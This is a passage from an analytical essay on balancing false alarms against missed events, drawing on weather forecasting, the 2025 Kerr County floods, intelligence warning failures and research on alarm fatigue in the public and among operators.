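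The National Weather Service's forecasts were well calibrated one to three days ahead, but its three-day forecasts put the chance of rain about 6 percentage points too low on average. That error is the opposite of what we might expect if a public agency were blamed more for unexpected rain than for unexpected sunshine. CustomWeather did better than the agency two and three days ahead, while the agency did best for the next day. The Weather Channel's forecasts for seven to nine days ahead were at best as good as stating the usual chance of rain.

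Rankings like these depend on the place and the measure. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of Oklahoma City forecasts from the National Weather Service and the main local media, and found that no source was clearly best.

The Weather Channel's early forecasts overstated probabilities, at least for part of the year. The complaint theory may explain some of this, but the case for it rests more on plausibility than on data.

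### The Texas floods of July 2025

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose more than 27 feet in about two hours. The floods killed at least 135 people in the region, 117 of them in Kerr County, where two more were still missing that September. The dead included 25 children, two counsellors and a director at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt.

The disaster can look like the opposite of over-warning, but the National Weather Service did warn the county. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives the times of the main alerts:

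| Time | Alert | Sent to mobile phones? |
|---|---|---|
| 1:18 p.m., 3 July | Flood watch for a region including Kerr County | No |
| 1:14 a.m., 4 July | Flash flood warning for an area including Hunt | Yes |
| 3:33 a.m. | River flood warning from Kerrville downstream | No |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency near Hunt | Yes |
| 5:34 a.m. | Flash flood emergency from Hunt to Kerrville | Yes |

The river reached flood stage at Hunt at about 3 a.m., so the first warning gave people there 106 minutes, more than the 65-minute average the agency aims for in flash floods. The first phone alert that covered Kerrville, about nine miles downstream, came only 26 minutes before the flood there, well short of that goal. The river flood warning had come two hours before the flood reached Kerrville, but it predicted only moderate flooding and didn't go to phones.

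The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees concluded in their *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) that Kerr County officials had "effectively" disregarded the state's alerts and were "substantially absent from duty". The county judge, who leads the county's emergency response, was away. The emergency management coordinator was ill and asleep, and nobody was standing in for him. Under the county's own plan, a flash flood warning might call for notifying the public and evacuating low-lying areas.

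The state had tried to prepare counties the day before. A timeline presented to the Texas House of Representatives lists a statewide weather call at 10 a.m. on 3 July, with 468 connections. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that investigators found no evidence that anyone from Kerr County joined a state preparation call that day. According to the House timeline, some counties prepared while others carried on as usual. Lawmakers also heard that local officials had reacted very differently to the warnings, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

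The weather office began trying to call Kerr County's coordinator and its sheriff's office at about 3:38 a.m. It reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the coordinator at 6:19. The office had no permanent liaison with local officials; that post was one of six vacancies among its 27 positions. Staff told the Office of Inspector General that the vacancies had not affected their work that night. The Kerr County Lead (2025) reported that the county could also send its own phone alert but took hours to do so.

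Camp Mystic's leaders knew of the weather alerts, but the camp's written plan was for campers to stay in their cabins during a flood. The leaders did not start evacuating until about 3 a.m. The investigating committees found that until then, all the campers could still have walked the short distance to higher ground.

Fear of a false alarm may have played a part. On the Monday after the flood, Dalton Rice, Kerrville's city manager, said that authorities had been reluctant to "cry wolf" and order evacuations. Rice took part in the response, so his account is direct evidence, but he gave it after the disaster, when caution about false alarms sounded better than being unprepared. According to KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025), he also went for a run beside the river between 3 and 3:30 on the morning of the flood and later said that "everything was fine". He may simply not have realized how much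 danger the city was in.

His explanation can't account for the county's main failures. The coordinator was asleep and the judge didn't know that a flood had begun, so neither was weighing a false alarm against a missed flood. In their summary, the committees blame absence and poor coordination and don't mention any fear of over-alerting.

There is also little sign that constant warnings had worn out the staff at Camp Mystic. The committees counted only two flash flood warnings for the camp during its summer seasons between October 2007 and July 2025, compared with 34 between 2002 and 2007. The change from county warnings to polygons came at the same time and probably explains much of the drop, though the committees don't make the connection. Staff may still have received alerts for other places, or become used to floods that didn't reach the cabins.

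County officials were plainly readier to act when heavy rain returned in July 2026. They had a command post running before the worst of it arrived, and the county judge declared a disaster at about 3:30 in the morning (KPRC's *Kerr County officials to hold briefing on flood response* (2026)). The Kerr County Lead's *Kerrville holds first media briefing, says no one missing after flood* reports the mayor's statement that accurate and timely warnings had saved lives, though he was speaking on the day of the flood and had nothing to compare the outcome with.

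The 2025 record also includes a clearly overstated message. The National Weather Service grades flash flood warnings by expected damage, and the lowest grade doesn't set off phone alerts. The local office, which covers an area prone to flash floods, wanted every warning to reach phones. It had therefore decided to label all of them "considerable" or "catastrophic", even though "considerable" is supposed to mean that a flood poses a significant threat to life and requires urgent action.

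Sending more phone alerts may well have been right in such a dangerous area. But whether a warning triggered an alert depended on its stated severity, so the office could lower its threshold for alerts only by overstating the danger of ordinary floods. The first warning on 4 July was labeled "considerable", but even a minor flash flood warning from that office would have carried that label. The office did not change the label to "catastrophic" until 4:03 a.m., about an hour after the river had reached flood stage at Hunt.

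## Intelligence warnings: what the record shows

Intelligence agencies also have to choose between false alarms and missed events, but they have no public record like the one for tornadoes. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, notes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings. Most of what outsiders know comes from inquiries into failures. Grabo (1987), who had spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, writes in *Warning Intelligence* that successes often go unnoticed because agencies can rarely prove that a warning averted a disaster.

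Nobody can calculate an intelligence agency's hit rate or false alarm ratio, so the evidence on alarm bias comes from famous cases and from a few studies that scored large numbers of ordinary judgments.

### What a strategic warning is

A tactical warning tells military commanders that an attack has begun or is about to begin. A strategic warning comes early enough for a government to respond, for example by moving troops or trying diplomacy. Davis defines strategic warning as noticing important changes in a threat in good time and communicating them effectively to policy officials. It doesn't have to predict the day of an attack. Davis cites a working group which held that a country surprised by an attack but ready for it is better off than one that expected the attack but had not prepared.

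Davis writes that analysts who are too cautious about predicting a threat take the blame for failing to warn, while those who warn too readily face criticism for "crying wolf". Timing makes the choice harder, because officials may not believe a warning issued before there is hard evidence, but waiting for proof may make it too late.

Grabo rejects always reporting the worst case, which some people see as a way out of the problem, because warnings would soon lose all credibility. But she agrees that some dangers call for action even at a low probability, which is also the logic of the cost-loss rule. She thinks a judgment in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have prompted action.

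In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) draws on earlier writing and interviews with practitioners to describe a warning mindset "focused on possibilities over probabilities". That is good advice on what to watch for, but analysts can't use it to decide when to warn, because almost any attack is possible.

### The threshold cycle

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, use the term "accountability ping-pong" for what happens when critics punish each kind of error in turn. After an agency misses an attack, critics blame it and it lowers its warning threshold. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again and becomes more likely to miss the next attack. In terms of signal detection theory, the agency moves back and forth along the same ROC curve without getting better at distinguishing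 real threats from false ones.

Changing the warning threshold in this way could be wasteful. In the worked example, if the forecaster warns at 1% after a missed event and at 20% after a run of false alarms, and spends half her time at each threshold, her total cost averages about 1,750, compared with 1,255 if she had stayed at 5%. But staying at 5% wouldn't have prevented criticism, because she would still have had some misses and false alarms, any of which could have started the cycle.

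Blame can also prevent an agency from improving. Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies protect themselves by making their forecasts hard to check. An analyst might call an event "quite possible", which could mean one chance in ten or seven in ten. Or she might add so many conditions that no outcome could prove her wrong. Nobody can draw a calibration curve from forecasts like these, so the agency can't find out which analysts or methods do best.

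The cycle is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers don't measure it, and they describe nearly all their curves as speculative. Showing that an agency's threshold had moved would require data on hits and false alarms from before and after each scandal, as Brooks and Correia had for tornadoes. In the tornado record, the threshold seems to have risen after a season of disasters, though under the cycle it should have fallen.

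Famous cases can still provide some evidence. If the cycle explains a failure, earlier criticism should have pushed the agency towards that kind of mistake, and the mistake should come from the agency's threshold for warning rather than from what its analysts believed.

### The 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Tetlock and Mellers note that critics blamed the intelligence failure before the attacks on drawing too few connections between pieces of evidence, and the mistaken Iraq estimate on drawing too many.

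The cycle predicts that a disastrous false alarm will follow a disastrous miss. But if the cycle also explained the miss, the agencies should have been criticized for false alarms in the preceding years. The reviews that Davis summarizes mostly criticized analysts for missing threats, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and India's nuclear tests in 1998. A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld claimed in 1998 that analysts had often been years late in detecting dangerous weapons programmes. Such criticism should have lowered the threshold before 2001.

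On 6 August 2001, the CIA warned President George W. Bush that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States, but it couldn't give him a date or a target. The CIA had been slow to tell the FBI about two al-Qaeda members who had entered the country and later took part in the 11 September hijackings. The national commission on the attacks blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. A lower warning threshold would not by itself have pieced together what the agencies knew.

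The cycle explains more of the Iraq estimate. After 2001, analysts had good reason to fear missing another threat. The agencies had also badly underestimated how advanced Iraq's nuclear programme was in the past, as inspectors discovered when they entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War.

The main fault of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq was an exaggerated probability. It stated that Iraq had hidden weapons, whereas an analyst who had only lowered her threshold for a warning would have written that Iraq might have them and that even a modest chance was worth worrying about. Fear of blame may have encouraged the exaggeration, but there were other causes. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors, so the accusation was easy to believe. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball had also invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

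Most agencies also wrongly concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq was importing were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, when they were for conventional rockets. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, suggests that the agencies may have made this error more likely by focusing on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons instead of comparing the possible uses of the tubes.

### Israel in 1973

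In Israel in 1973, a false alarm seems to have led to a missed warning. That spring, Egyptian troop movements and reports of a coming attack persuaded the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, to order an expensive partial mobilisation, but no attack came in May. When Egypt and Syria massed their forces again in the autumn, Israel waited until the morning of 6 October to order a large-scale mobilisation, and the attack began that afternoon.

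The expense of the first alert gave Israel's leaders a reason to wait the second time. But Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely in May as well, so the false alarm had not been his. He relied on what Israelis called "the concept", the theory that Egypt would not attack until it could strike Israel's airfields from the air, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, put much of the blame on this theory. Egypt also disguised its preparations as an exercise. Grabo says this simple trick can work even on experienced intelligence services.

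The uneventful May probably did more harm by making Zeira look right. A single peaceful month is weak evidence about who judged the odds better. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of war at 5% and another at 30%, and a prime minister trusts them equally. If no war comes, her confidence in the first adviser should rise only from 50% to about 58%, because the second also thought peace was more likely than war. Outcome bias might lead her to stop listening to the second adviser altogether.

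A lower threshold for mobilising could have made up for Zeira's mistaken belief. In May, Elazar mobilised despite Zeira's doubts, which would have made up for an error by Zeira then too. So the case gives some support to the cycle as an explanation of why commanders waited, but the cycle doesn't explain why the intelligence was wrong.

Accounts also differ on whether Egypt planned to attack in May. Grabo points out that a warning can be correct when an agency issues it but look false later because the enemy has changed his plans. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from a well-placed informant in Berlin, but each postponement turned them into false alarms. Neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940.

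### Threat inflation

Political threat inflation means exaggerating a danger to win support for a policy. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, more than a month before US intelligence agencies finished their estimate. The estimate recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau was not convinced that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that Department of Energy experts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges. The public version left out many of the caveats.

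A threat inflated for political reasons can look like a cautious analyst's warning, but the two have different causes. An analyst who fears blame for a miss has a reason to warn too readily of any threat she is assigned to watch. A politician who wants a war has a reason to exaggerate the threats that would justify it and play down the rest. Officials who oppose a war can distort the evidence to make those threats look smaller. Tetlock and Mellers observe that American liberals often suspect conservative analysts of inflating the danger from Iraq, while conservatives suspect liberal analysts of understating the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran to encourage negotiations.

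An auditor could tell the two apart by comparing public statements with the classified estimates behind them and checking whether the errors follow the speaker's preferred policy across several threats. For Iraq, the gap between the estimate and the public claims is good evidence of threat inflation. It is less clear whether political pressure distorted the estimate itself. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it found no evidence of this, but said analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt.

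A leader can also take a threat very seriously without exaggerating it. Tetlock and Mellers cite the journalist Ron Suskind's account of Cheney's views, in which even a 1% chance of missing such weapons in Iraq was intolerable. A threshold of 1% is right if a missed event is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Critics could reply that the ratio was much lower here, because acting on a false alarm meant starting a war. This dispute is about consequences, and neither position justifies reporting a 1% chance as a certainty.

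### What officials get wrong in surveys

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them students at advanced military colleges. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true, which gave him over 60,000 judgments. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

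The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did about as well as 775 online workers who took one of the same surveys, and worse than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasts about world politics. The volunteers answered different questions, so the second comparison is rough.

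| Stated chance | True for officials | True for online workers | True for Good Judgment Project volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Overconfidence differs from alarm bias because it distorts high and low probabilities in opposite directions. An overconfident analyst overstates the probability of threats she thinks likely and understates the probability of those she thinks unlikely. If a service relied on such analysts and acted only on threats rated at 20% or higher, it would ignore every threat they rated at 10%, even if 32% of those threats were real.

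Friedman also found that participants' estimates were too high on average. For 280 of his questions, he wrote two opposite statements and randomly chose which one each participant saw. For one question, some participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to about 100%, but the total averaged 110% and was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

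The participants tended to believe whatever statement they read, threatening or not. People with this bias would overestimate both the chance that a ceasefire will hold and the chance that it will collapse. Friedman suggests that this may contribute to threat inflation, which could happen if agencies mostly ask their analysts about threats. The effect is fairly small, adding about 5 percentage points to the average estimate, while statements rated at 90% were off by 33 points.

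The surveys can't test the threshold cycle, because participants weren't deciding when to warn and had no reason to fear public blame for a wrong answer. They also answered quickly, without the research that goes into an intelligence report. Friedman therefore treats the results as a measure of officials' intuitions.

### What analysts get right in reports

Analysts look better in studies of real reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their errors were mostly due to underconfidence. Events they called likely happened somewhat more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes (2017),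 in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which were worded clearly enough to convert into probabilities, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

Underconfidence can look like alarm bias when the threats are unlikely. If an analyst gives a 20% chance to attacks that happen 10% of the time, a government that responds to threats above 15% will respond too often. But the same analyst will underestimate the chance of threats she considers likely, so she isn't alarmist in general.

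The Canadians may have done better than Friedman's officials because they were writing about subjects they followed for a living. Some of their forecasts may also have been easy, since forecasts that nothing much will change usually come true. Mandel's examples in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, include a forecast that neither of two countries was likely to decide to start a war within six months. Fear of blame could also have made the analysts hedge, though the scores alone can't show why they did.

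The American results are more mixed. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from the National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966, which were joint assessments by the American intelligence agencies. Nearly 80% of the judgments he could test were correct. The agencies did badly in the late 1950s but became highly accurate in the 1960s. Friedman describes their judgments from the earlier period as quite overconfident. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. If he is right, agencies can respond to mistakes by getting better at reading the evidence, a possibility the threshold cycle leaves out.

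In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 American reports published between 2012 and 2014. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. Friedman summarizes the forecasts as overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

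Stastny and Lehner also compared the reports with a prediction market, where people from several intelligence agencies bet points on the same questions. On average, the market's probabilities were about 11 percentage points closer to the truth. But the readers' own opinions may have affected the probabilities they inferred from the reports. When a reader's estimate was above or below the average for a report, her personal view was on the same side 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, argues that researchers can't yet say whether the market is more accurate than the reports.

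These studies don't show a general alarm bias among analysts, who were too certain in some cases and not certain enough in others. A better test would score forecasts of harm separately from other forecasts to see whether analysts overstate harm in particular.

### Why policymakers wait

A warning can also fail because the people who receive it don't act. In an opinion piece for the national security website The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer argues that policymakers have a personal reason to wait. If they act on a warning and nothing happens, everyone can see whose mistake it was, but if they ignore a warning that turns out to be right, they can share the blame with colleagues and predecessors. In the blame formula, f is high for them and m is low, so they need a higher probability to act than the public interest requires.

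His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American agencies predicted it correctly and publicly, but governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and sent most of their military aid only after the invasion began. By contrast, a company whose intelligence team he led moved its staff out of danger in time.

The argument is reasonable, but the examples are weak evidence for it. He chose cases in which the warning came true, and a fair test would include warnings that governments were right to ignore. Governments may also have had good reasons to wait in 2022. Sanctions can deter an attack as a threat only if they are not already in force, and moving a company's employees is much easier than changing a country's foreign policy. Davis gives a less cynical explanation for policymakers' reluctance. Their money, troops and attention are limited, and whatever they commit to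 a threat that never appears is unavailable for one that does.

This reluctance gives analysts a motive to exaggerate. Grabo insists that a warning is useless unless it convinces the decision-maker, and Proctor includes persuasion among the basic principles of warning. Suppose a minister halves every probability he hears. An analyst who believes there is a 20% chance of an attack may report 40% so that the minister ends up at 20%. Once he notices, he will discount her figures even more, and he will be unable to tell when she really means 40%.

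### Which remedies work

Calibration training, which teaches people to match their stated probabilities to how often they are right, has the best experimental support. Friedman randomly chose some participants to read an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took them about two minutes. He then compared Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. The 689 participants who read the explanation averaged 0.274, and the 643 who didn't averaged 0.291.

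Training improved participants' scores, but even those who received it did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. About 91% of their gain came from expressing less certainty. Each participant took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. Friedman cites other studies in which longer training also helped, including one where intelligence analysts became more accurate after watching six instructional videos.

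The same lesson could do harm elsewhere. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that general warnings against overconfidence may simply shift analysts' thresholds and make them underconfident, as the Canadian analysts already were. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome unlikely to put the chance closer to 40% than to 10%. This suits his surveys, where many of the statements were true. But attacks are rare, and an analyst who raised every 10% chance of an attack to 40% would issue many exaggerated warnings. She would do better to correct her probabilities using her own record on similar questions.

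A second remedy is to make analysts compare rival hypotheses, as they might have done with the aluminium tubes. This addresses the tendency to favour whatever statement is being considered, because the probabilities of all the possible explanations have to add up to 100%. But there is little evidence that the formal techniques work. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that nobody had shown that the agencies' standard exercises had the benefits their training courses assumed. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that earlier experiments found that British analysts showed little confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some seemed to reason in a more sophisticated way than the official technique required.

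Comparing hypotheses can also make analysts more or less alarmed, depending on which hypotheses they add. Considering an innocent use for the tubes would have weakened the case against Iraq. Rumsfeld's commission wanted analysts to consider more dangerous possibilities, such as a hostile state buying missiles instead of developing them. According to Davis, it expected them to assess the consequences of any such possibility they couldn't rule out. That helps with planning but can lead to over-warning if nobody also asks how likely each possibility is.

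Tetlock and Mellers propose scoring analysts' probabilities in a way that penalizes overstating and understating equally. An analyst who inflated a danger to get attention would then get a worse score. Political leaders would decide separately how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm, and could ask for a second set of scores weighted by that choice. Someone who thought a 1% chance of an Iraqi bomb justified action could argue for that threshold in public, but would have no justification for asking analysts to report a higher probability.

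The Canadian studies show that agencies can score their forecasts, but they don't test whether scoring would break the cycle of blame. Tetlock and Mellers expect politicians to resist, because few want to admit that they accept any chance of missing a nuclear or radiological attack. Taken literally, a demand for zero misses would require agencies to accept an unlimited number of false alarms.

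## How people respond after repeated false alarms

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the worked example so far assumes that everyone takes protective action after every warning. If earlier false alarms make people less likely to respond, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, the forecaster may do more good by warning less often.

The idea comes from laboratory work that Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, published as a book in 1984. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he threatened participants with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. Unlike Breznitz's participants, who knew that the threat had passed, the public often has to guess, because the National Weather Service has no regular way of telling people that a tornado warning was false, or why (Trainor, Nagele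 and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*).

### Two reasons to ignore a warning

People may stop responding because they learn that the warnings predict little. Imagine a woman who has just moved to a town with warning sirens. She thinks the share of warnings that come true is equally likely to be 25% or 5%. After five false alarms, she should put the chance that the share is 25% at about 23%, and her estimate that the next warning is real should fall from 15% to about 10%. But if she had known from the start that 25% of the warnings come true, she would have learned nothing from the five false alarms and would have as much reason to respond to the sixth warning as to the first.

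In July 2020, a crew accidentally set off the siren of a dam above Carnation, a small town in Washington State, along with a recorded message that the dam had failed and everyone should leave. The siren gave eight false alarms in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site when it sounded and found that nobody else was coming, and one resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. These alarms came from mistakes and faulty equipment, so they carried no information about the dam.

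People may also ignore a warning they believe because protection would cost them more than it is worth. In the worked example, a shopkeeper might face the same loss of 20 as everyone else but have to pay 3 instead of 1 to protect himself, a cost-loss ratio of 15%. The forecaster warns whenever the chance of the event is at least 5%, and about 14% of her warnings come true. Because that is below 15%, a shopkeeper who hears only a siren does best to ignore it every time, even though she is nearly certain on some of those days. He doesn't distrust her, and he would have ignored the first siren too. If she raised her threshold to 20%, about 37% of her warnings would come true, and he would do better to respond.

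Tornado warnings make this problem worse because they cover a much larger area than a tornado's path. Even when a tornado comes, it misses most of the people who took shelter, so a resident's chance of being hit is far lower than the share of warnings that come true.

Only the newcomer shows a cry-wolf effect, because earlier false alarms changed what she did. A better explanation of the sirens' record would help her, while the shopkeeper needs cheaper protection or more precise warnings. When a survey finds that people respond weakly in places with many false alarms, that result alone can't show whether they are like the newcomer or the shopkeeper.

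### The tornado evidence

Most of the earlier studies on hurricanes and floods that Trainor and colleagues reviewed found no cry-wolf effect. The evidence on tornadoes is more mixed.

The strongest evidence for an effect comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

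Deaths are a better measure than what people say they would do, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone took shelter. False alarm ratios may be high where tornadoes are hard to see or develop quickly, and such tornadoes could kill more people however well the public responds. A regression can adjust for these differences only as far as the data describe them.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews, all within a month of the event, and compared people's answers with the actual false alarm ratio in their county.

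Respondents to a survey by Trainor and colleagues greatly underestimated the number of false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though the false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that were false alarms) was over 50% in most areas. These ratings didn't predict who took protective action, but the actual ratio did. Each extra percentage point was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any action, and about 5% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. The researchers believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between the ratio and behaviour, but urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties.

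In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto used four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016. The actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in respondents' counties predicted neither what they believed about false alarms nor whether they said they had acted on a warning. Respondents put the ratio at 39% on average, when the average for their counties was about 87%. Around 30% lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false.

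People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. This is hard to interpret because people who thought the alerts were accurate were also more likely to act. The two beliefs should be near opposites but were almost uncorrelated, so respondents may not have understood "false alarm" as the researchers did. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% a warning with no good basis, and 7% a test or a malfunction.

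The respondents in Lim and colleagues' surveys also didn't seem to resent false alarms. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. But people often misjudge how they will behave.

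### Why the studies disagree

A lack of data doesn't explain the conflict. Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio would lower the odds of taking action by about 18%. Judging from Lim and colleagues' published p-values, a fall of more than about 6% would be hard to reconcile with either pair of their surveys.

Trainor and colleagues may have exaggerated the effect because their three-year average of the false-alarm ratio included the year of the event they were asking about. If a tornado struck, it lowered the county's ratio and gave people who saw or heard it more reason to take shelter, while a false alarm did the opposite. Some of the link between the ratio and sheltering could therefore come from the latest event rather than from years of false alarms.

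The two surveys also measured different things. Lim and colleagues counted both collecting supplies and going to a safe place as protective action, while Trainor and colleagues found the strongest effect on sheltering. Trainor and colleagues asked about an event from the previous few weeks, which people should remember better than an older one.

Another possibility is that people's response declines mostly before the false alarm ratio gets very high. Nearly all of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in places where the great majority of warnings were false. If people respond less as the ratio rises from 50% to 80% but hardly change after that, a survey in the Southeast would miss the effect.

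Finally, deaths could rise a lot even if average behaviour barely changed. This could happen if 5% of residents stopped sheltering because of false alarms and they lived in the most fragile homes. Surveys also can't include anyone who died.

Some cry-wolf effect seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. If it exists, it probably doesn't come from residents counting false alarms, since both surveys found that people had little idea of the actual ratio. They might instead respond less because they see neighbours stay on the porch or hear broadcasters sound unconcerned, but none of these studies tested that.

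### Operators who hear alarms all day

Nurses, pilots and guards hear far more alarms than the public does and usually find out soon whether each one was real. Researchers who study them distinguish compliance, which means reacting to an alarm as if there were a problem, from reliance, which means taking no action while the alarm is silent. A nurse complies when she runs to a patient whose monitor is beeping, and relies on the monitor when she does other work because it is quiet.

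Several experiments have found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while missed events reduce only reliance, according to *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016). In theory, lowering an alarm's threshold should reduce compliance, because more of the alarms are false, but increase reliance, because silence becomes a better sign that all is well. One explanation for the drop in reliance is that false alarms are so noticeable that operators lose trust in the whole system. Another is that operators are so afraid of missing something that any sign of unreliability makes them check even when the system is silent.

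Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 72 students, who saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to say whether it contained a 3. An automatic system first signaled whether it had detected a 3. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 to look again. In one version, 40% of the system's alarms were false and 20% of its all-clears were wrong.

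When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, students with this version looked again more often than any other group, after all-clears as well as alarms. When they described it as sorting two types of tissue, students with the same version looked again least often. Wiczorek and Meyer think this supports the second explanation, fear of missing something, though the results only partly matched their predictions. The experiment also suggests that people who can easily check an alarm will often do so instead of ignoring it.

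False alarms don't always reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a simulated flying task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert system produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and in another it produced four false alarms for every miss. Pilots with the second system complied less with its alerts, but they flew better and judged conflicts more accurately. They could apparently leave the traffic display alone while the alert system was silent. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that extra false alarms can be justified in such systems.

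Outside the laboratory, the loss of compliance can be much more serious. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The intruders set off an alarm, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the uranium storage building heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work. The intruders, one of them an 82-year-old nun, only wanted to splash blood on the building to mark it as evil. Dillon, Burns and John (2018), in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis*, note that the alarms worked as designed but staff failed to follow them up properly.

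The officers were right that any given alarm was almost certainly false. If the site had 300 false alarms a month and one intrusion every ten years, the chance that an alarm was real would be about 1 in 36,000. But if each check took ten minutes, checking all 36,000 would take 6,000 hours of the guards' time, which would be well worth it to stop a theft of uranium. The guards had to do the tedious checks, while other people got nearly all the benefit, so the guards had a reason to ignore alarms that the site's owners would have wanted checked.

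The hammering should have changed the officers' minds, because an alarm and an unexplained noise together are much stronger evidence than either alone. But the hammering may not have helped if the officers who heard it didn't know about the alarm.

Operators may also silence an alarm altogether. Dillon and colleagues report that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had kept its gas alarm in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. In January 2010, a heart patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died after their heart rate fell for about 20 minutes. Someone had turned off the bedside crisis alarm the night before, but other alarms were working, and none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on three hallway signs. Investigators blamed the nurses' desensitization to alarms more than the disabled alarm.

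### Adding credibility to the worked example

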